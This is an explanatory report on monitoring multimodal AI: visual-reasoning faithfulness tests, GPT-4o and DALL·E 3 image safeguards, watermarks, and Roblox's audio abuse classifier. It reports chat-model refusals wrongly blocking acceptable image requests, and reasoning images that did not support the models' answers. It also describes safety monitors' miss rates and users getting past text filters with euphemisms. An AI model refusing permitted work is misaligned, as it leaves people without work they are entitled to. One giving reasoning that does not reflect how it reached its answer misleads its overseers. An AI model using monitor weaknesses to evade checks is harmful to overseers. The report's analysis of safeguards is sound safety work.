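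In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these pictures affect the answer, using two open models that zoom in on parts of a picture, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They first replaced each model's crops with crops of the wrong area, leaving the written reasoning unchanged. They then kept the original crops and added mistakes to the written reasoning.

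| Change in accuracy on V*, in percentage points | DeepEyes | Pixel-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong crops | −1.05 | −1.64 |
| Mistakes in the written reasoning | −13.09 | −8.20 |

The effect of the wrong crops was too small to distinguish from chance. A judge model rated the original crops as supporting the answer only 50% of the time for DeepEyes and 26% for Pixel-Reasoner. Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded the models for including crops whether or not they were useful.

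However, the first test probably understates the importance of the crops. If a model had already written "the scarf is red" after looking at the correct crop, it could still answer from that sentence after the crop was replaced.

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test and newer models. The researchers first removed problems that a caption pipeline could solve. One model wrote a detailed caption for each picture, and another tried five times to answer from the caption. The researchers discarded any problem it answered correctly at least three times and kept 1,200 problems, including some on geometry, 3D scenes and everyday photographs.

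The models could then request changes to the picture, such as an extra line or a highlighted object, and a separate program drew them. In another version of the test, the program returned plausible but wrong pictures.

| Correct answers | Written reasoning only | With requested drawings | With wrong drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
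| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

The requested drawings rarely helped, but the wrong ones influenced the models. On 3D scenes, the four models' average accuracy was about 14 points lower with wrong drawings than with the requested ones. Across all problems, the wrong drawings changed 33% to 54% of answers, depending on the model, although some would also have changed between two identical runs.

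The drawing program often carried out requests poorly. On a scale of 0 to 1, a judge model rated the requests at 0.96 or higher for relevance, but rated the resulting pictures at only about 0.6 for how well they matched the requests. A log that contains the instruction "circle the left-hand valve" is therefore poor evidence of what the model received next, because the program may have circled the wrong valve.

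### What a log of pictures must keep

For the prescription, a useful record of a model that crops and rotates might look like this:

```
original photo      -> file as the user sent it
photo for the model -> resized file, scale factor
step 1              -> rotate 180 degrees, resulting picture
step 2              -> crop lower half, resulting picture
model's note        -> "The dose is 2.5 mg"
checks              -> OCR text, classifier scores and versions
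answer              -> "Take 2.5 mg once a day"
```

With this record, an investigator can see whether the decimal point was still visible after resizing and whether the crop included it. The model's note helps the investigator find the relevant step, but developers can't always get such notes. Anthropic's models that support the current computer tool omit the text of their reasoning by default, and a developer has to request a summary.

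To save space, an operator could store the original photograph and the exact coordinates of each crop, then recreate the crops when needed. This works for simple operations if the operator also keeps the same version of the image software. It is less reliable for pictures from a generative model, since the same instruction may produce a different picture. The operator also needs to save screenshots when they are taken, because the page may change later.

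When a model takes actions, the log should also include the result. OpenAI advises developers to check the actual outcome instead of relying on the model's final answer. In its sample task, the model must open a parcel's pickup details, and the program checks the page to confirm that they are open.

Keeping all these pictures brings back the privacy problem that the short caption avoided. The patient's name may appear in the original photograph, the resized copy, the rotated version and the OCR text. A program that hides the name has to find it in all four, even where it is upside down.

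## Image generation: from a written prompt to a model that draws

In 2023, ChatGPT's chat model wrote a prompt and a separate model, DALL·E 3, drew a picture from it. In March 2025, OpenAI switched to GPT-4o, which can base a picture on the whole conversation, including any images in it. As of late 2026, OpenAI still uses written prompts, but they no longer contain everything that determines the picture.

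### The written prompt in DALL·E 3

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 talked with the user and wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 to expand vague requests into detailed descriptions. DALL·E 3 took in only text, so the conversation could affect the picture only through the prompt.

OpenAI used this text for several safeguards. GPT-4 could refuse to write a prompt, a moderation classifier checked the messages between ChatGPT and the user, and blocklists caught forbidden terms. GPT-4 also rewrote requests to fit OpenAI's rules. It removed the names of public figures, for example changing "Lebron James as a jockey" to "A professional basketball player as a jockey". It also described branded objects in generic terms and added details such as ethnicity when the user had not described the people in the picture.

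The rewritten prompt was also easy to record. Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which offered DALL·E 3, returned this prompt with every picture and did not let developers turn the rewriting off. An application could therefore show the rewritten prompt to the user and store it with the original request.

Rewriting a prompt sometimes changed things the user had not asked to change. In one of OpenAI's examples, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings in a potato palace. In another, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park also changed the park. Anyone could find the cause by comparing the original and rewritten prompts.

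OpenAI could have rewritten prompts more reliably by running a second language model after GPT-4. On its test of how well prompts followed its guidelines, better instructions for GPT-4 raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second model raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with only the better instructions, partly to avoid the extra delay.

### Where checking the prompt fell short

An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures even when the prompt didn't name them, as with "a famous pop-star". OpenAI therefore extended its refusals and blocklist, and added a classifier to check the finished pictures.

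It then tested the launch version on 500 prompts from early users that were likely to produce images of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, which included the new classifier, blocked another 29.0%. Only 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure. The chat model's refusals would not have been enough on their own, since the image component blocked almost as many requests.

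Users could also get around a text filter by describing what they wanted in harmless words, such as "red liquid" for blood. The early version also occasionally drew something suggestive when the user hadn't intended it, for example from a prompt about a person enjoying a picnic in a park, and no filter could reasonably have blocked that text.

OpenAI ran into the same mismatch when it trained a classifier to detect sexual pictures. It first labelled each training picture by whether its prompt was safe, but unsafe prompts often produced safe pictures, so many labels were wrong. OpenAI then corrected labels using the pictures themselves. It also pasted small sexual images into harmless ones so that the classifier would learn to check every part of a picture. On 64 difficult pictures, many with only a small offensive area, the original classifier caught 1 and the final system caught 50.

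When this classifier flagged a picture, the system could resend the prompt to DALL·E 3 with a setting that steered the drawing away from sexual content. The rate of unintended suggestive pictures fell to 0.7% on prompts chosen to provoke them. Both attempts used the same prompt, so a log of the text alone would not show that the system had discarded a picture and drawn another.

### How GPT-4o draws from the conversation

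DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a picture. GPT-4o generates images autoregressively, producing a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. OpenAI has published few details beyond this. Its *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) includes a sample picture of a whiteboard with the diagram "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels", which suggests that a diffusion model turns GPT-4o's tokens into the final image. But the diagram is weak evidence, because it is part of a demonstration of how well the model draws handwriting.

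The important change for monitoring is in what the drawing depends on. In simplified form:

```
2023:   prompt  = GPT-4( conversation )
        picture = DALL·E 3( prompt )

2025:   picture = GPT-4o( conversation, uploaded pictures, earlier drafts )
```

In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user uploads a photograph of a cat and asks for a detective hat and a monocle. Over the next few messages, the user asks the model to turn the result into a scene from a video game, then to add a menu screen with the cat's character profile. The user never describes the cat, because its appearance comes from the photograph and the earlier drafts.

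### "Make it look more like the second photo"

Suppose a user uploads a photo of their living room and then one of a friend's, and asks for redecorating ideas. The model draws a draft, and the user replies, "Make it look more like the second photo."

In a pipeline, a chat model that accepts images would have to describe in words what the new image should resemble, for example as "a living room with a green velvet sofa, brass lamps and a framed family portrait". The image model would then draw any green sofa that fits the description and a made-up family in the portrait.

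A native model has the friend's photograph itself. It can match the exact sofa and the evening light, and it may also copy the faces in the portrait, although nobody asked for them. The user's eight words don't mention any of this:

| Words | What they refer to | Where an investigator would find it |
|---|---|---|
| "it" | The latest draft | The generated picture |
| "the second photo" | The friend's living room | The uploaded files, in their original order |
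| "more like" | The colours, the furniture or perhaps the faces | A comparison of the new picture with the photograph |

The same words could also be a request for a sexual deepfake if the draft were an erotic drawing and the second photo were a portrait of a colleague.

The image model known as Nano Banana 2 occasionally copies and pastes from the user's picture without being asked, a limitation listed in its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*.

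### The safeguards around GPT-4o's pictures

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes checks at three points:

| Point | Check | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Before the image tool starts | The chat model refuses | The conversation |
| After the chat model calls the tool | Classifiers block the request | Text and uploaded pictures |
| After the picture is finished | Classifiers and a monitor block the picture | The picture itself |

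The monitor is a reasoning model that takes in images, and OpenAI trained it to apply the company's content rules. OpenAI tested the checks by measuring how often the system avoided producing unsafe pictures and how often it allowed acceptable requests. OpenAI ran each test with only the two blocking stages, then with the chat model's refusals added.

| Source of the test prompts | Not unsafe, blocking only | Not unsafe, with refusals | Not wrongly refused, blocking only | Not wrongly refused, with refusals |
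|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Automated red teaming | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the red teamers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse requests reduced unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. The tradeoff was worst for violent, abusive or hateful pictures, where wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. One likely reason is that the chat model has to decide before the picture exists, whereas the final check can detect whether a battle scene is gory.

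The real-world scenarios scored worst on safety, with 6.8% of results unsafe even with all the safeguards. OpenAI does not explain why. These prompts were text only, so the test closest to ordinary use left out uploaded pictures, one of the main new sources of risk. The automated tests included uploads, but OpenAI did not publish separate scores for them.

Uploaded photographs of children needed their own safeguard because a photograph can convey a real child's face in a way that a written prompt can't. OpenAI prohibited edits to realistic pictures of children at launch and built a classifier to detect such pictures. In a test on almost 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the realistic children but only 78% of the realistic adults, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. About one in five of its "realistic child" labels was wrong.

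OpenAI relaxed its rule on public figures at the same time. It had tried to prevent all pictures of them with DALL·E 3, but it let GPT-4o draw adult public figures unless they opted out. OpenAI still refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. A blocklist can catch the artist's name, but if a user uploads one of the artist's paintings and asks for "this style", a safeguard would have to recognise the painting.

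Some harm can't be detected from either the prompt or the image. OpenAI acknowledged that people might use the model to bully someone in ways only the victim would understand. For example, a drawing of a particular cake or dog could be such a message, so OpenAI has to rely on people reporting this kind of abuse.

### Whether a written prompt still exists

In OpenAI's API for developers, the chat model still passes a written prompt to the image model, according to OpenAI's guide to the image generation tool. The developer chooses a chat model, such as GPT-6 Astra, and an image model, such as GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. The chat model automatically revises the user's prompt, and the API returns the revised text with the picture.

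In the guide's example, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and the style is heartwarming. If the user complains that the cat should have had the scarf, a developer who logged the revised prompt can find the misunderstanding there.

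This is closer to the DALL·E 3 pipeline than the word "native" suggests. The main difference is that the image model can also receive pictures. For the living room, the revised prompt might be "Change the lighting and furniture to match the second photo". This would record how the chat model interpreted the request, but not what is in the photo. The guide doesn't specify whether the image model receives anything else from the conversation, so the revised prompt may not include all the text it receives.

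OpenAI has not disclosed who writes the text that ChatGPT's image tool receives. The 2025 addendum describes a call to an image tool without explaining whether GPT-4o wrote new text for it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, refers to "all text and image input" that the image tool receives, but does not identify who writes the text. ChatGPT probably works much as the API does, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

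Google's newest image model is Nano Banana 2.1, from October 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Google built the previous version, Nano Banana 2, on the language model Gemini 3 Flash, and that single model takes in text and pictures and produces both. This design doesn't need another model to write a prompt but could still use one, and it is unclear whether Google's Gemini app does.

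Google's Nano Banana 2.1 accepts up to 14 reference pictures and can use results from Google's web and image searches, according to the Japanese news report *グーグル、画像生成AI「Nano Banana 2.1」発表 画像出力料金およそ半額* (ASCII.jp, 2026). A generated picture may therefore depend on images the user never uploaded, and a useful log would have to include those too.

### How well the current checks work

OpenAI kept the same three points of control for Images 2.5. A language model checks each request before it reaches the image model, then a monitor checks the input text and pictures, and finally the output picture. The system also analyses uploaded pictures together with the prompt to detect harmful edits, which is necessary to catch a deepfake request worded as "make it look more like the second photo".

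OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules. Sunburst and Flare are the two versions of Images 2.5.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

The differences in the last column are too small to distinguish from chance. They also hide large differences between types of harm. For sexual content, the system blocked 89.1% of Sunburst's requests and showed an unsafe picture in 0.52%. For violent and non-violent wrongdoing, it blocked 10.2% and showed an unsafe picture in 2.86%. If every blocked request would otherwise have led to an unsafe picture, the share that the checks caught was:

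sexual content: 89.1 / (89.1 + 0.52) ≈ 99%

wrongdoing: 10.2 / (10.2 + 2.86) ≈ 78%

The second figure is based on few cases. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 245 prompts on wrongdoing, of which the system blocked 25 and showed unsafe pictures for 7. A gap this wide still makes sense, because nudity is visible in a picture, but a diagram of a lock may look the same whether it is meant for a lesson or a burglary.

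The card for Images 2.5 does not report how often the system blocks harmless requests, the measure that the chat model's refusals worsened most in 2025. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI has improved the balance between safety and overblocking or only safety.

### Why a picture can wait for a check

A monitor can judge the whole picture at once when it is finished, and users are already waiting for it. GPT-4o took up to a minute to draw a picture in 2025. A 1.5-second check would make a one-minute wait 2.5% longer, which few people would notice, but the same delay would disrupt a conversation with GPT-Live.

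Developers can give up some of this advantage by showing pictures before they are finished. OpenAI's API can send one to three partial pictures while the image model is still drawing, so that the wait feels shorter. OpenAI's card describes a check on the final picture but does not mention partial ones. If an application displays a partial picture without checking it, blocking the final version comes too late. A developer who wants a blocking check can leave partial pictures off.

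Checking the finished picture matters more as models get better at drawing text. A user could ask for a poster that answers a dangerous chemistry question, and the answer would exist only in the pixels. OpenAI tested for this by giving Images 2.5 evaluations designed for language models and having it draw its working and final answer. The model did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI still applies its biological safety rules to every picture going in or out. It reports that its image monitor is about as accurate as the equivalent for text, but gives no figures.

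### Watermarks and provenance data

People who see a picture outside ChatGPT have to judge it without access to the conversation that produced it. OpenAI labels its pictures with C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of where a file came from. This metadata is separate from the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't capture it and a website can strip it from the file.

OpenAI has therefore added SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to pictures from ChatGPT and the API. SynthID makes small changes to the pixels that people can't see but a detector can find. TechSpot reports that Google puts it in every Nano Banana 2 picture, and that people used the Gemini app's SynthID check more than 20 million times in its first few months. OpenAI also built an internal search tool that helps its staff check whether a picture came from GPT-4o.

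These marks help to answer whether an AI system made a picture. They are much less useful for finding out why it looks as it does. If the friend found their family's faces in the redecorated living room, an investigator would need several records:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA metadata, as OpenAI describes it | The picture came from OpenAI's model | The request and the photographs behind it |
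| SynthID watermark | An AI system generated or edited the picture | Who asked for it, and why |
| Revised prompt | How the chat model interpreted the request | The faces in the friend's photograph |
| Uploaded photographs | What the model could have copied | What it did copy |
| Results of the safety checks | Whether a classifier flagged anything | Anything the classifiers missed |

The friend could use the watermark to show that the picture was artificial, but only the company or the user could supply the original photographs. A missing mark proves little, because someone may have removed it or used a model that doesn't add one. A watermark also doesn't distinguish a harmless edit from a deceptive one, since a real photograph with a brighter sky and a fabricated scene of a politician taking a bribe could carry the same mark.

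## Roblox voice chat: a filter that listens to the sound itself

OpenAI's image monitor checks the finished picture as well as the prompt. Roblox, an online platform where people play and build games, similarly uses a voice safety classifier that scores players' speech for abuse directly from the audio, without transcribing it. The speakers are people, so the case shows what such a filter can do at scale, but not how well it works on AI speech.

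### Transcripts for training only

According to *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024), Roblox built a system that transcribes voice chat and runs a text filter on the transcript. It used this system only to prepare training data for a classifier that works on the audio itself. Before the classifier, Roblox had almost no automated moderation of voice.

Roblox players produced 1.1 million hours of voice a day in 2025 (Roblox, 2025), so transcribing all of it would have been too slow and expensive. A classifier has less work to do than a speech recogniser because it only produces a few scores instead of writing out every word in sequence. Roblox also considers volume and tone important for judging abuse, but it gave speed and cost as its reasons for not transcribing live speech.

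To label the training data, a program split recordings at silences, an open-source recogniser transcribed the pieces, and Roblox's filter for written chat sorted the transcripts into types of abuse. The classifier then learned to predict those labels from the sound:

```
Training:  voice clip -> transcript -> text filter -> label
Live use:  voice clip -> classifier -> scores -> warning or penalty
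```

### From one language to thirty

Roblox started with WavLM, an openly available speech encoder, and trained it further on its own voice chat. This version needed 102 milliseconds of computing for each second of sound, which was too slow for live use. Roblox then trained a model half the size to imitate a larger one built on the encoder from Whisper. The smaller model needed 50 milliseconds per second of sound and had similar accuracy, so a 15-second clip would take about three quarters of a second. Roblox chose 15 seconds as the longest clip because 75% of utterances are shorter.

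Roblox has released three versions of its voice safety classifier that anyone can download. The table combines figures from Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) and *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026), and from the latest model card. Recall is the share of abusive clips that the classifier catches when it wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

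| | Version 1 (2024) | Version 2 (2025) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 94.6 million | 120.2 million | 320 million |
| Languages | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| Machine-labelled training audio | 2,400 hours | Over 100,000 hours | 250,000 hours |
| Human-labelled training audio | None | Amount not published | 29,000 hours |
| Recall in English | 30.9% | 59.1% | 67.9% |

Version 3 gives a separate score for each of eight categories: requests for personal information, discrimination, harassment, sexual content, illegal or regulated content, dating and romance, profanity, and disruptive audio. Roblox's internal system handles up to 10,000 clips a second.

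Roblox's model card gives the English precision as 68.5%, so nearly a third of the alarms in the test were false. Together with the recall and the 1% false-alarm rate, this reveals how common abuse was in the test set:

abusive clips / harmless clips = (0.685 / 0.315) × (0.01 / 0.679) ≈ 0.032

About 3% of the test clips were therefore abusive. As with GPT-4o's voice classifier, precision would be lower where the problem is rarer. If only 0.1% of clips were abusive, the classifier would wrongly flag about 15 harmless clips for every abusive one it caught. Roblox said in 2024 that it used conservative thresholds for warnings, which reduce false alarms but let more abuse through.

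### What transcript labels can teach about tone

Most of the training labels came from transcripts. Suppose two players say "I'm going to kill you", one while laughing in the middle of a game and the other in a cold, quiet voice. The recogniser writes the same sentence for both, so the text filter gives both clips the same label. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would also give both clips the same score. The audio it receives contains the difference in tone, but training on these labels teaches it to ignore that difference.

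The classifier could still learn to use tone as a clue to the words. If players who swear often shout, shouting makes it more likely that an unclear word is a swear word. A player shouting for joy might then get a higher score than one who says the same thing calmly. The classifier can also learn the recogniser's mistakes. Random errors matter little over thousands of hours, but if the recogniser regularly turns a harmless phrase into an insult, the classifier learns to flag that phrase.

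Roblox acknowledged in 2025 that labels from transcripts "can't fully capture the nuances" of voice chat, and fine-tuned version 2 on human-labelled clips. People labelled about 10% of version 3's training audio. If they judged the sound as well as the words, the classifier could learn something about tone from their labels. Roblox has not published a test of whether it did, such as playing it the same sentence in a friendly voice and a threatening one. It also left disruptive audio, the category least likely to depend on words, out of version 3's published evaluation.

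Roblox's research suggests that its classifier improves when it is trained to imitate a text model. In *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024) trained a speech classifier to produce vectors matching those a text encoder produced from the transcript. After training, the classifier needed only audio. The table gives its average precision, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. The last column gives the estimated score for random guessing, based on each category's share of the test audio.

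| English category | Ordinary training | Training with text vectors | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 93.8 | 95.4 | 64 |
| Racism | 66.3 | 77.3 | 11 |
| Bullying | 37.2 | 40.8 | 15 |
| Dating and sexting | 35.4 | 37.9 | 12 |

The classifier did best on categories with recognisable keywords. Whether speech is bullying often depends on who is speaking to whom and what came before, which a short clip and its transcript may not reveal. Liu and colleagues conclude that detecting toxic speech depends mainly on understanding its meaning.

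Checking words alone may catch much of what Roblox is looking for. PC Gamer's *'Humans still surpass machines'* reports a 2025 talk in which Roblox's Kiran Bhat said a list of 50 keywords covered the "vast majority" of offences. Bhat also said moderators need to consider tone and intensity.

People have to label tone by hand. *ToxicTone* (2025) describes a collection of Mandarin speech labeled for whether each clip is toxic and where the toxicity comes from, including the way someone speaks. Training a classifier on such labels rewards it for distinguishing the laughing player from the cold one.

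### What happened to players' behaviour

Roblox can block a written message before anyone reads it, but it doesn't hold back speech in the same way, so the classifier checks speech while the conversation continues. Roblox aims to act within 15 seconds, usually starting with a warning on the speaker's screen. A separate model determines the penalty, and players who continue after a warning can lose access to voice chat.

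Roblox said that reports of severe voice abuse fell by 15.3% and violations per minute of speech fell by 11.4% after the initial rollout. It later said that abuse reports per hour of speech had fallen by more than 50% in the United States. Roblox did not describe a control group for any of these figures. The company made more than 40 safety improvements in 2024 alone, and some of those may have contributed. Players might also report less abuse if they expect the system to catch it.

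There is better evidence that penalties themselves change behaviour. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports two randomised experiments run on Roblox over 26 days in 2024. One gave 511,304 users a suspension of either an hour or a day for their first violation in a month. The other gave 262,745 users a suspension of either one or three days for their second violation.

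| Effect of the longer suspension on the share who reoffended | One day instead of one hour | Three days instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Over the whole experiment | −6.7% | −8.1% |
| Three weeks after the suspension began | −3.1% | −4.6% |

These are relative changes. In the group suspended for an hour, 27% reoffended, so a reduction of 6.7% means about 2 fewer reoffenders per 100 users. The one-day suspension worked best on people with no earlier violations, whose reoffence rate fell by 12.6%.

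The experiments covered many kinds of violation, and every case started with a report from another user. The results support longer suspensions, but they do not measure the effect of the voice classifier or its warnings. To measure that, Roblox could randomly choose which players receive warnings for a few weeks and compare how the two groups speak afterwards.

### Audio classifiers for conversations with AI

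Some safety classifiers for AI conversations check both the sound and a transcript, as *AudioGuard* does. Its developers put training text through a synthesiser and a recogniser so that the text classifier would get used to transcription errors. They compared the system with Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio, which they had prompted to judge the same recordings:

| | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
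| Correct on its developers' three tests | 87% | 61% | 47% |
| Correct on four outside tests | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| Time per recording | 1.4 s | 3.2 s | 2.5 s |

The outside tests are a fairer comparison. For their own tests, the developers kept only harmful clips that ordinary transcript moderation had missed, and they counted an answer about speech as correct only if the system identified both the type of voice and the type of content. The speed comparison also favours AudioGuard, because it ran on a local machine while the other two systems ran over the internet.

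Having both sound and text doesn't always improve a judgment. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, made 24,000 synthetic spoken dialogues, each with one unsafe turn, and had six audio models rate their safety from the sound, the transcript or both. The sound provided evidence that the words did not, but in some models one input interfered with the other. People given both the sound and the transcript found 97% of the unsafe dialogues in a sample but wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones, so human judgment is an imperfect standard.

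None of these figures can be compared directly with Roblox's recall, which was measured on real voice chat. A developer who wanted to use Roblox's classifier on an AI model's speech would need to test it again, because it was trained on audio from players' microphones to apply Roblox's rules. Its categories also do not include an assistant imitating the user's voice, which OpenAI built a separate classifier to detect in GPT-4o.

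### Explaining a penalty and hearing an appeal

A text filter can identify the word that led to a penalty, but Roblox's voice classifier produces only scores, such as 0.93 for harassment, which give a player little to learn from or dispute.

*Voice chat moderation AI frequently hallucinates, resulting in a false ban*, a user's January 2026 complaint on Roblox's developer forum, describes warnings and an unexplained ban after an ordinary conversation that included the words "potato chips". A reply, apparently from Roblox staff, says they could not reproduce the problem with that phrase. The thread contains no recording or transcript, so readers cannot tell whether the classifier made a mistake.

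Roblox could transcribe only the clips that the classifier flags. If the mix of speech matched its English test, that would be about 3% of clips, avoiding most of the cost of transcribing them all. If the transcript contained a slur, the notice could quote it. If it contained nothing offensive, the classifier might have made a mistake or responded to something in the voice, or the recogniser might have missed a word. Such a clip would be a good candidate for human review before any penalty.

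However, such a transcript can show only that the player broke a rule, not why the classifier flagged the clip. AudioGuard keeps a clearer record because its final decision follows written rules, for example:

block if child's voice ≥ threshold A and sexual content ≥ threshold B

A moderator can see which rule applied and check the recording for both features. In 2024 Roblox was exploring a more limited approach, a model that detects selected keywords along with the type of abuse, partly to give people more context when penalizing them.

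For an appeal, the recording is more useful than either a score or a transcript. Roblox records voice chat and deletes it after seven days if nobody reports a violation and the system detects none, according to Roblox's *How can I stay safe while using voice chat?*. Human moderators handle appeals, and overturned decisions become training examples. Epic Games has a clearer retention rule for clips that players submit with reports. In *How long will Epic keep the voice chat audio clips*, Epic promises to delete them after 14 days or when the penalty ends, whichever is later, with up to 14 more days for an appeal.

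Appeals are worthwhile. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the EU's Digital Services Act. The figure covers all kinds of content, and people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right, so it is not an error rate for voice moderation.

Appeals about tone are harder to settle than appeals about words, because moderators can replay a clip to check for a slur but may disagree about whether a joke sounded threatening. Roblox checks for such disagreement by having several people label the same examples, and it reconsiders the policy or training if their labels agree less than 80% of the time. A rule about tone that failed this test would be a poor basis for suspending users.

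Changing the rules is also slower without text. A company can add a new insult to a word list immediately, but it has to train a sound classifier on examples of that insult. When Roblox changed its voice policy, it added a separate output for the old rules so that it could still train on older labels. It has also explored using player reports to create temporary rules while it trains the next model.

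### Languages and accents

Version 3's accuracy varies greatly between languages, although Roblox set the false-alarm rate to 1% for each. The last column repeats the earlier calculation for each language.

| Language | Recall | Precision | Abusive clips in the test, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 29.5% | 67.1% | 6% |
| Arabic | 30.2% | 79.5% | 11% |
| English | 67.9% | 68.5% | 3% |
| Polish | 75.2% | 94.9% | 20% |

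The classifier misses about seven in ten abusive clips in Czech and one in four in Polish. Part of the gap may come from the tests, since the Polish set contains far more abuse and may contain more obvious examples. That mix also largely explains the higher precision in Polish. But Czech players probably get much less protection from abuse than English-speaking players do.

Text can help here even if the finished classifier never receives it. Liu and colleagues had only 615 hours of German training audio, compared with 4,080 in English, but matching the speech vectors to text vectors raised their score for bullying in German by up to a relative 23%. *AudioGuard* reports that training its text classifier on English alone improved its results in all 17 languages tested. Those tests used machine-translated sentences and synthetic voices, so real conversations may be harder.

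Roblox has not published results by accent, so the English figure of 67.9% could hide large differences between, say, Scottish and Indian speakers. Going back to transcripts might not fix this, because speech recognisers also make mistakes with unfamiliar accents, and the training labels may already contain those mistakes. Roblox could check for unfair penalties by having people with different accents read the same harmless sentences and comparing how often the classifier flags each group.
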